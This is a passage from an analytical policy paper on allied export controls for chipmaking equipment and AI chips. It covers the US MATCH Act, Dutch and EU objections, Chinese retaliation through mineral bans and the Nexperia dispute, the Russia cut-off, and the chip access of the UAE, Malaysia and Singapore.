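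If an ally did not align its controls with American ones, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to that ally's companies. It could claim authority over a machine directly or restrict the American parts inside it. The bills would extend the direct claim to foreign machines with any American content and to those containing chips presumed to be made with American technology, which probably covers every modern lithography machine. Under the House text, Washington would also write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations and the penalties. The American controls could be lifted if the ally later aligned, but they would return within 60 days of a finding that it had materially weakened its own controls.

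The Senate and House texts trigger controls in very different ways. Under the Senate bill, officials must certify either that an ally has aligned or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine American security. An administration that disliked the bill could conclude that neither was true, and nothing would follow automatically. Under the House text, controls follow unless officials certify alignment, so doing nothing leads to enforcement. The difference matters because the White House opposed the bill in August 2026, according to Semafor, although conservative groups such as Heritage Action were lobbying for it.

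Congress had not passed either version by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its bill by 36 votes to 8 in April. The House passed its defence bill in July, mainly along party lines, while the Senate's remained stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). On 3 December the MATCH Act received the same clearance as the AI Overwatch Act to be included in the final defence package, which neither chamber had yet voted on.

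People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the main change was to the servicing rules. Toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so, which is closer to the House text. The final deadline is less certain. Hindustan Times reports eight months, which would fit either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension.

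### How the Act changes an ally's choice

Suppose the Netherlands gains 6 in security by withholding older immersion machines from China, loses 10 in sales, and has no rival supplier whose orders it could win. It will sell the machines unless someone offers it at least 4 to withhold them. Now suppose Washington can block three-quarters of those sales on its own authority. Selling then brings the Dutch only 2.5 and reduces their security by only 1.5, because China still goes without most of the machines. A payment or penalty worth 1 is now enough to keep them in the coalition.

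If Washington could block every sale, leaving the coalition would affect only the Dutch government's control over the paperwork, which it would probably want to keep. This is roughly what happened with the two older models in 2024.

It is unclear how much Washington can block. It has a lot of leverage over ASML, which makes its deep ultraviolet light sources in San Diego and buys other American components. But ASML would have to break either Dutch or American law if the Dutch government ordered it to keep serving Chinese customers, and it could lose the Chinese market if China punished it for stopping. The bill's sponsors expect that allied governments would rather write their own rules than leave ASML in that position.

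### The case for the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors base their case on uneven export controls. The Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* argues that adversaries that cannot build chokepoint equipment themselves should not be able to buy it from America's partners. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes an "allied gap" between American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers and those of the Netherlands and Japan. Chinese factories have bought deep ultraviolet machines heavily since 2023, which suggests that the gap has had consequences.

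The case for the bill is also commercial, because American toolmakers are tired of giving up sales that Tokyo Electron can make. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the bill's aim as closing gaps that let China buy from foreign suppliers and leave American producers at a disadvantage. The House text does more than most security laws to protect American companies' competitive position. It forbids officials to extend the deadline in a way that would harm those companies' technological lead over allied ones, and it includes a provision that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match.

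This helps explain why allies suspect that Washington is partly looking after its own industry. The security argument can still be sincere, because a control that only pushes orders to a Japanese competitor costs American companies money without keeping anything from SMIC.

### The Dutch objections

The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The government regards export licensing as a national decision and prefers to judge sales case by case. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

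Critics of the bill also point out that Washington wants Dutch machines kept out of China while American companies sell chips there. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) lists this among the inconsistencies they see in American policy. Europe made a similar complaint under CoCom, when Reagan was blocking pipeline orders while American farmers sold grain to Moscow. The argument was a good one in early 2026, when the Trump administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. It is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 and Congress has put tighter chip limits in the same defence package. Americans can also answer that a chip wears out in a few years, whereas a lithography machine helps China replace foreign chips for decades.

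The cost to ASML is large but probably bearable. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, so the revenue loss would equal nearly three-quarters of its Chinese business. The estimate therefore probably includes machine sales that would be lost along with the service contracts. Dassen also argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's own toolmaking. Whether he is right depends on how far Chinese toolmakers can get without foreign machines.

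The bill could hurt China fastest by restricting servicing. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have already bought enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to affect them, but that yields at Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. It does not say who made this estimate, and factories that have already lost American servicing may have learned to cope better than it implies. If the estimate is about right, the late change from a ban to a licence matters more than any of the deadlines, because the Commerce Department could then decide how much harm to cause, and when.

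Companies outside the dispute would also suffer. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type that carmakers and electronics firms use in large numbers. Hindustan Times warns that China could not expand this production without new deep ultraviolet machines. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) compares a halt to maintenance with the Nexperia dispute of 2025, when carmakers ran short of simple chips within weeks. Shortages would develop more slowly after a halt to maintenance, since machines would fail one at a time, but the risk explains why European governments see the bill as a threat to more than just ASML.

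### Japan and China

Japan's interests are clearer than its public position. Tokyo Electron depends on China more than ASML does, Nikon sells the only alternative to ASML's immersion machines, and Japan relies on American troops for its defence. Japan's chipmakers would also gain if the bill held back Chinese competitors. If the Dutch aligned with the United States and Japan did not, Nikon could take orders that ASML had to refuse, so each government has reason to check what the other will do. A joint deadline helps because neither would have to restrict sales before the other did.

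China has tried to deter Japan and the Netherlands from aligning with US export controls. When Japan announced its controls in 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, reminded his Japanese counterpart that Washington had once used similar tactics against Japan's own chip industry. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. IO+ reports that China also protested against the 2023 Dutch controls, and that analysts expect retaliation against European industry if the MATCH Act passes.

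In the inequality, these threats add to the cost of staying, while Washington's penalties add to the cost of leaving, so an ally threatened by both may end up worse off than if neither had threatened it. Beijing's threats are weaker if American law would stop ASML's sales whatever the Dutch did, because punishing the Dutch would not bring the sales back. China might still retaliate to encourage European governments to resist Washington harder, or to discourage them from giving in early.

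### How the European Union could answer

The European Union joined the Dutch in objecting to the bill in late 2026, according to Amuse on X. Bernd Lange, a German member of the European Parliament, and others argue that selective American enforcement could damage European trust in Washington's leadership on technology. Lange also steered the anti-coercion instrument, the EU's most obvious means of retaliation, through the Parliament.

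The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023, covers cases where a foreign country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or a member state. The MATCH Act seems to fit this definition closely, because Washington would threaten controls on Dutch machines unless the Netherlands adopted a particular export policy.

The procedure is slow. The European Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member governments then vote on whether it counts as coercion, which requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must then try to negotiate. The Commission can impose countermeasures only after that, such as tariffs, limits on American firms' access to public contracts, or restrictions on services and investment. An ally with 150 days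 to align could run out of time before the EU had finished deciding. The law also covers threats, so the EU could start earlier, but it might have to treat a bill that Congress has not yet passed as a threat by the United States.

The EU had not used the instrument by early 2026. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for its use that January, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries over Greenland, but Trump dropped the threat within days. The episode showed that at least one large member state was prepared to invoke the instrument in a dispute with Washington, but not whether a majority would vote for it.

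The instrument has a more basic limitation for ASML, because it would let the EU put pressure on Washington over the MATCH Act but could not supply the company with American parts. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey certain listed foreign laws, and it could add the MATCH Act to the list. That would leave ASML worse off, since it would face penalties in Europe if it obeyed the American law and lose American components if it broke it. Britain and France took this approach in the pipeline dispute of 1982, but most of the companies involved, which made compressors and turbines, depended less on a continuing supply of American technology than ASML does now.

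Countermeasures are therefore more useful as a bargaining threat before the bill takes effect than as a remedy afterwards. The threat is also more believable if other European industries expect to suffer, which may be why opponents mention the car industry so often.

### Pax Silica

While they fought the bill, the Dutch joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that the State Department launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026, the same day as the European Commission.

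Members promise to cooperate on investment, protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern" and respond to unfair trade practices. The declaration is a political statement with no common list of controlled goods, no veto over one another's licences and no penalty for members that sell to those countries. In these respects it requires even less than the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the Netherlands did not have to give up any ASML sales to sign it.

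The Dutch government said it had waited in order to move together with its European partners. Gore-Langton gives another motive. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington mainly to lobby against the MATCH Act, and his government hoped that a reputation as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough. A month earlier, the Dutch government had blocked an American takeover of Solvinity, the company that runs its login system, because it feared that the data could become subject to American law.

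Joining Pax Silica and opposing the MATCH Act were thus parts of one Dutch policy, which was to cooperate with Washington on terms the Dutch could set themselves. This did not persuade Congress enough to keep the bill out of the defence package. One explanation is that joining required little, so a government that opposed further controls had just as much reason to sign as one that supported them. Congress could therefore infer little from the signature about what the Dutch would do next.

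### Consent, payment or compulsion

Most of the record mixes consent and compulsion, but comparing what the allies did with what Washington could have done alone helps separate them a little. In 2019 Washington had no legal power to block exports of the extreme ultraviolet machine, so the Dutch decision to do so needed at least some consent, even if a threat to cut off parts lay behind it. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese again went beyond what American law then required of their companies, and they had security reasons for doing so. But the Dutch left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and Washington compelled controls on those two machines by imposing its own. The Dutch took over the licensing a year later.

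There is little public evidence that the United States has paid its allies for their cooperation. Washington seems to have offered them exemptions from American rules, which are valuable only because it had threatened to apply those rules. The Senate bill describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable path. Officials would assess which incentives might work, but the bill provides no money for them. Compensating ASML and Tokyo Electron for lost Chinese sales would cost billions of dollars a year, and no American politician is likely to propose that.

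The coalition looks fairly stable on the newest machines. The Dutch argue that their present restrictions are sufficient, but they are not arguing to lift them, and extreme ultraviolet machines have stayed out of China for seven years under several governments in both countries. The coalition is much less stable on older immersion machines and on servicing, where the allies see smaller security gains and larger losses. If the Act passes, the most likely outcome is a repeat of 2024 on a larger scale, with The Hague and Tokyo issuing their own rules shortly before the deadline to keep control of licensing.

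Such an agreement would probably be weaker than one the allies had wanted. A government that signs to avoid an American rule still has to inspect its own exporters and decide which repairs count as restricted servicing, and it can do both half-heartedly. Washington would have to watch for this. Even governments that supported the CoCom controls failed to notice the Toshiba sale for years. The House text also expires after five years. Chinese factories would know that date in advance, and an ally that had aligned only under pressure could ease its controls then.

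## When the target has a powerful partner

When the coalition cuts off Russia, China is the third power, meaning the target's strong partner outside the coalition. It might play the same role if Washington cut off a developer in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. When China is the target, it defends itself with the same tools it could use to defend a partner. Most of the evidence on retaliation comes from disputes in which China was the target, so it probably overstates what China would risk for a partner.

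### Replacement and punishment

A third power can replace what the coalition withholds, or it can punish the coalition's weakest member until that member gives up. Both change the sum that decides whether a member stays. Without a third power, a member stays if G + T ≥ L + B, where G is the security it would lose by leaving, T is any payment for staying, and L and B are the sales it has given up and the rivals' sales it could capture. Now let r be the share of the withheld supply that the third power replaces, and E the retaliation the member expects, which is the damage multiplied by its probability. The member stays if

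(1 − r) × G + T ≥ L + B + E.

Suppose the security gain is 10, the payment 4 and the sales at stake 12. The member stays because the gain and payment total 14, which is more than the 12 in sales it gives up. If the third power replaces 30% of the supply, the security gain falls to 7, the total falls to 11 and the member leaves. It also leaves if there is no replacement but it expects retaliation of 3, which raises the expected loss from staying to 15. Smaller amounts of both can have the same effect. With 15% replacement and expected retaliation of 1, the member leaves because it would gain 12.5 by staying and lose 13.

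The formula holds the sales at stake constant, which exaggerates the effect of a good substitute. If the third power takes 30% of the target's orders, a member that leaves the coalition will gain fewer orders. If the sales at stake also fall by 30%, to 8.4, the member in the example stays after all. A substitute does the most damage to a coalition when it eases the target's shortage but the target still badly wants the members' own products.

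The third power needs fewer resources to punish a coalition than to replace the goods it withholds. Replacement takes factories and a steady flow of goods, while punishment can be directed at one government, and a threat may be enough if that government can't withstand much pressure. Punishment works best against a coalition whose members all sell the same thing, since one departure can end the cut-off.

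The coalition's leader can respond by raising T. In the example, an extra payment of 1 would keep the member in the coalition after replacement of 30% or expected retaliation of 3. The third power also has to make its threat believable, but an exporter that stops selling loses revenue and encourages customers to look for other suppliers.

### Black knights and profiteers

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, whose collection of sanctions cases gives the 34% success rate, call a third power that supports a target a "black knight". The standard example is the Soviet Union, which supported Cuba after the United States stopped trading with it. Early statistical tests of whether black knights make sanctions less effective gave inconsistent results.

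In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early separated two kinds of helper that older tests had lumped together. Some are companies in third countries that profit by filling the shortages sanctions create. Others are governments that give the target aid at their own expense for political reasons. Early expects the political kind to be much rarer, because such a government needs a strong motive and spare resources, and would rather trade if trade were enough.

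He tested this on 96 cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. He reports in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), his summary for Cato Unbound, that a single country greatly expanding its trade with the target makes the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed that year. A modest increase in foreign aid, about $230 million a year, makes success 9% less likely, and a similar fall makes it 9% more likely. These are changes in a yearly chance of success that is already low. Traders may also favor targets that would have held out anyway, which would make the helpers look more important than they are.

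Early's most awkward finding for a chip coalition is that US allies are far more likely than other countries to undercut sanctions for profit. He had found the same pattern earlier in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. Allies tend to be rich, open to trade and well placed to sell what American companies no longer can. The alliance also gives them political cover, since Washington dislikes punishing an ally it needs. His main case is the United Arab Emirates (UAE), whose trading hub, Dubai, sold to Iran for decades. The trade accelerated after the UAE signed a defence agreement with the United States in 1994. In August 2012, when Iran was taking payment for its gas in gold, Turkey's gold exports to the UAE reached $1.9 billion, up from $7 million the month before.

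*Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting* (cusfp), a newer study, complicates this. Large, long-standing deployments of American troops are associated with less sanctions-busting trade, but only in countries that have a formal defence pact with the United States. Without a pact, the troops make little difference and may even be associated with more. So Japan and South Korea, which have both the pact and the troops, may be more reliable members of a chip coalition than Early's results suggest, and the Gulf states less reliable.

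Rival powers do not help every target either. Between 1995 and 2019, countries under American trade sanctions did not generally trade more with Russia, and their trade with China fell by even more than their trade with the United States. Such an average can obscure a few heavily supported targets, and sanctioned economies often shrink and buy less from everyone. But China has clearly not replaced American goods routinely.

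Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that states have about their allies. One is abandonment, in which an ally fails to help when needed. The other is entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a quarrel it does not share, or shares only in part. Washington's threats raise the fear of abandonment, and China's raise the fear of entrapment. Snyder argued that reducing one fear tends to increase the other. If the Dutch government copies every American chip control, for example, it becomes a more valued ally but exposes Dutch companies to Chinese punishment.

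Targets can also fear that their partners will abandon them. Soviet aid to Cuba ended around 1990, and the Cuban economy shrank by about a third in the following years. By Early's figures, losing that aid should have made American sanctions more likely to succeed, but the Cuban government survived and conceded very little.

### Russia after 2022

Russia is the clearest full case of a chip cut-off in which a third power did not take part. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and 38 other economies restricted exports of chips and other technology to it. These included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the whole European Union, so the restrictions covered nearly every maker of advanced chips. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers, whose Elbrus and Baikal chips had no other source. China, Hong Kong, Turkey, India and the UAE did not join the restrictions.

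Russia's chip imports fell sharply at first. In June 2022 Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, said that global chip exports to Russia had dropped by 90%. Imports recovered within months. The Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks Russian customs records, found that Russia imported $2.5 billion of semiconductor goods in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. In the first ten months of 2023 its imports of goods that matter most on the battlefield, a wider group that includes chips, were only about 10% below their level before the controls.

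Russia's chip imports recovered mainly through China. Mainland China and Hong Kong supplied about 87% of them at the end of 2022, up from 33% a year earlier, and more than half of those goods were made elsewhere. Nikkei examined Russian customs data and found at least $740 million of chips labelled as American in large shipments between the invasion and the end of 2022. About three-quarters of the transactions came from Hong Kong or mainland China. In this case, China was mostly a place to buy other countries' chips and much less a supplier of its own.

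These figures are in dollars, so they overstate the recovery in quantity. The Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies calculated that China's prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for other buyers. If the price of everything Russia bought rose by 87%, imports worth 10% less than before the war would amount to only about half the former quantity. The two studies cover different goods and years, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that r was well below 90% and that Russia paid high prices for what it got.

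China's support also had limits. Raimondo warned in March 2022 that Washington could "essentially shut" SMIC down if it supplied Russia, since SMIC's factories rely on American equipment. The big Chinese manufacturers were mostly careful, and small trading companies with no US business to lose carried much of the trade. In December 2023 President Biden threatened foreign banks with penalties for handling payments linked to Russia's war industry. Chinese banks started refusing Russian payments, and shipments of the most sensitive goods from China and Hong Kong fell in the following months. A coalition can therefore limit replacement supplies by threatening a powerful partner's firms, even if it cannot change that government's policy.

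China criticised the controls on Russia but did not withhold rare earths from Europe or Japan to get the controls lifted. It let its companies profit, which required little sacrifice, and reserved its main means of punishment for its own disputes.

Four years of the cut-off failed to coerce Russia into giving up the war, but it probably did better at denying Russia technology, particularly for AI. Weapons mostly use cheap, common chips that thousands of distributors stock, whereas a large AI model needs thousands of expensive processors from a few makers. Herman Gref, who runs Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops much of Russia's AI, said in 2023 that these processors were the hardest hardware to replace. Some still got through. Bloomberg found that an Indian company shipped about 1,100 advanced AI servers worth $300 million to Russia between April and August 2024. At eight processors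 per server, that is roughly 9,000 chips, enough for a useful cluster but far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that leading American developers use.

### China's retaliation in 2025

China began limiting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. Its market share allows it to do this. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, and mines 36% of its antimony.

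Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) describes how the ban caused shortages and how some companies got the materials through third countries. Russian buyers had similarly been supplied through Hong Kong. Even a dominant producer can struggle to enforce a ban on one customer when everyone else can still buy.

The rare-earth controls were broader and did more damage. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing required licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them, wherever the customer was. Licences came slowly, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week in May for lack of magnets. Some European car-parts makers also stopped production lines. In late May Washington told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. The two sides reached a deal in London in June. By early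 July the United States had lifted the software restrictions, about five weeks after imposing them, while China approved more magnet exports.

The second round began with the affiliates rule of 29 September. BOL's *China acusa EUA de ampliar sanções e ameaçar cadeias globais* (2025) reports that China's Commerce Ministry promised to defend its companies. In a separate statement, the ministry condemned Japan for adding Chinese firms to its own list of restricted buyers but welcomed the removal of two others. Ten days after the rule, it announced controls that copied the American foreign direct product rule. From December, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value. Chinese officials would individually review applications connected with the most advanced chips, so TSMC, Samsung and ASML could need their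 approval for some exports.

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export limits on critical software from 1 November. Beijing insisted that its measures were defensive and that it would approve applications that met its rules, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Головне в Україні in *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*. Both sides then suspended their new controls under the Busan truce. The United States also halved its fentanyl-related tariff to 10%, and China agreed to resume buying American soybeans. In Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, Joe Mazur of the consultancy Trivium China says the results vindicated a strategy of "never striking first but always striking back".

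That description fits the October controls, but it leaves out that the suspension covered only the newest American rule. The restrictions of 2022 and 2023 on chips and chipmaking machines stayed in place, and China's access to Nvidia's chips was still unresolved after the meeting. Retaliation worked against controls that Washington had only just imposed and that few people there wanted to keep.

### The Nexperia dispute

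Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which the United States had put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after the affiliates rule appeared, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take the power to block decisions at the company. It said it feared the Chinese owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption from American restrictions. The Dutch denied acting on American instructions.

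On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese plant from exporting. Nexperia sent about 70% of the chips it made in Europe to China for packaging, so the ban hit carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and German manufacturers warned of stoppages. China began granting exemptions after the Busan meeting, and on 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order.

The dispute shows why a third power would choose a small member. The Netherlands had few ways to retaliate, and the ban hurt the German car industry more than Dutch industry, so The Hague faced pressure from its allies as well as from Beijing. Relief came partly from a deal between Trump and Xi that the Dutch had no part in negotiating. This would not have reassured a government that feared entrapment. The dispute is less direct evidence about chip controls, though, because China was punishing the seizure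 of a Chinese-owned company. The Dutch kept their restrictions on ASML's machines throughout.

Japan may learn a similar lesson. In January 2026 China restricted exports of goods with military uses to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan. In late November China again eased its mineral controls for the United States but gave no sign of doing the same for Japan, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. If the leader can settle its own dispute while a smaller member remains under pressure, E is higher for the smaller member than the leader's experience would suggest.

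### After the American rule of November 2026

The remote-access rule gave Beijing a strong reason to retaliate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that before the rule China was due to get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling. The Commerce Department published the rule on 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen to meet Xi. China accused Washington of breaking an understanding that the US would add no new technology controls while China kept supplying minerals.

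On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The United States did persist, but a week later China extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. China's public account of the summit did not mention chips.

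Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia economist at the bank Natixis, explains this restraint in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Beijing attributed the rule to Trump's harder-line officials and wanted to keep him on its side, since reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. Trump then gave Beijing some encouragement by helping bring Jensen Huang back as head of Nvidia on 23 November. Other analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that China was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own.

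Both views fit what China did. Its pause on rare-earth controls expires on 10 January and its mineral pause on 27 January, so Beijing can retaliate by letting either one lapse. Officials can also put pressure on a factory without announcing anything, by delaying its licence applications. Exports still need licences, and China never lifted its ban on supplying American military users, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). American officials had already complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

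The episode gives the coalition reason to expect China to retaliate less often, but little evidence of how much retaliation would hurt. If a ban would cost an ally 30 and the ally puts its chance at one in ten, E is 3, which was enough to make the member in the earlier example leave. The United States is trying to reduce the damage by working with Australia, India and Japan to finance mineral supplies outside China, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

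### The UAE changes sides, in part

The UAE is the best test of whether Washington can use chips to pull a developer away from China. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national-security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. G42 used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In late 2023, under American pressure, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. G42 sold its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company with Washington's approval.

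Two years earlier, in 2021, the same government had turned down a similar bargain when it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because Washington wanted limits on Huawei's role in the UAE's telephone networks. Huawei's telecoms equipment was cheap, good and already installed, whereas its AI chips were scarce and untested abroad. The UAE also had several possible suppliers of fighter jets but effectively only one of top AI chips. The contrast supports the idea that b, the share of a loss that others can replace, determines the outcome in these cases, though the terms of the two offers differed in other ways.

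The reward came slowly. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Reuters reported a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that by November 2025 Washington had licensed the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for the UAE.

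*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, moved the UAE into the group of countries with the easiest terms for American exports. It lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its cloud company Core42 are on the approved list, but if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply again to stay on it. The November rule kept these exemptions, so at the end of 2026 G42 can still buy advanced chips without a licence, though its current permission has just over three months left.

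Dropping Huawei was only part of what the UAE did to get the chips. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had flown dozens of airstrikes against Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles, and that its officials went directly to the White House to ask for the change. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Tahnoon and others had bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company for $500 million. The White House denies any conflict of interest. With so many favours involved, nobody outside the talks can say how much the break with China influenced the decision.

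The G42 deadline is an unusual answer to the assurance problem. If G42 were American-owned, Washington would find it harder to treat the company as a foreign risk and would have less reason to cut it off. But the UAE would lose some control of its leading AI company, which would become more subject to American law. The UAE has hedged elsewhere by joining BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, in January 2024.

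### Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore

Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025 and received a licence for the same number of GB300 chips that November. Humain promised to avoid Huawei equipment. But the kingdom did not get the Emirati exemption in 2026, and neither did Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Humain therefore still needs American officials to approve each large purchase. Chinese cloud companies, including Huawei's, run data centres in the kingdom, so Riyadh has an alternative for ordinary computing, though not for training large models.

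Malaysia had more to lose from the November 2026 rule because its data centres served Chinese customers. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, 55 of which were operating in November, and data-centre and cloud projects made up over a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of the year. The government did not protest much. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told reporters that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*).

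Malaysia complied because refusing would have put much more at risk. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the rule would take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027 in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption to data centres and delays to a quarter of the capacity under construction. The economy was growing at 5.5%. American companies were also the largest foreign investors, with about RM60 billion approved in the nine months, against about RM38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

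Malaysia has also tightened its own rules. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to move American AI chips, which one analyst in Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* saw as an attempt to avoid American controls. In November 2026 it told data centres not to serve Megaspeed and the six related entities that Washington had blacklisted, and it plans to make operators disclose the controlled chips they hold. Enforcement will be harder than the announcements suggest, because the trade ministry did not yet know which operators had Chinese customers. A bank analyst also explains in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that landlords that only rent out buildings and power may not know who uses the chips.

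Singapore has taken a narrower legal position. Its ministers have said it does not have to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but expects companies there not to use their ties to Singapore to get around them. In early 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. It is now investigating Megaspeed alongside the United States. Much of Singapore's economy depends on its reputation as a trusted place to do business, so it has reason to act against smugglers even without American pressure.

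China has an interest in discouraging this cooperation. In late 2025 it expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about a trade agreement that committed the country to align with some American economic restrictions. But after the November rule, China directed its public threats at the United States. Punishing Malaysia would hurt a government that China wants as a friend, and it would not restore access to the rented chips, because Nvidia's sales depend on the American licence.

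### Whether Huawei can supply the partners

A country that is a partner of both the US and China could resist a US threat to cut off its chips if Huawei had enough to sell. Bloomberg reported that in mid-2025 Huawei offered customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand its older Ascend processors, in quantities in the low thousands. The talks had produced no final deals, and the UAE showed little interest.

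Malaysia came closest to a public test. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that a local company would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors by 2026 for a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country. The US government had just warned that using these chips anywhere could break American export rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. The Chinese government replied that anyone helping to enforce the warning might break Chinese law. A buyer therefore had to weigh a few thousand Huawei chips against the risk of losing Nvidia as a supplier.

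Capacity is the larger obstacle. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Each has a TPP of about 12,500, against about 40,000 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Together they would supply less than two-fifths of the computing power of the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that the UAE discussed importing in 2025. These are plans, and Huawei has since moved to a newer chip, but no plausible revision would close a gap that large while Chinese developers are themselves short of chips.

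China could fill a smaller order more easily. The 35,000 chips that Washington licensed for the UAE in November 2025 would equal about a fifth of that planned Huawei output. Beijing could supply one favoured partner on that scale if it made its own developers wait. In Early's scheme this is political help, which requires spare resources that China lacks. Such help would be much easier to provide if SMIC's yields improved or if Chinese memory makers could replace the lost Korean supply.

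Huawei could also rent out compute from data centres in China, as it offered to do for some foreign customers in 2025. This would avoid shipping scarce chips abroad. The developer would then depend on Beijing as others depend on Washington, and a government that wants to keep its data at home may like that even less.

### Compute at home

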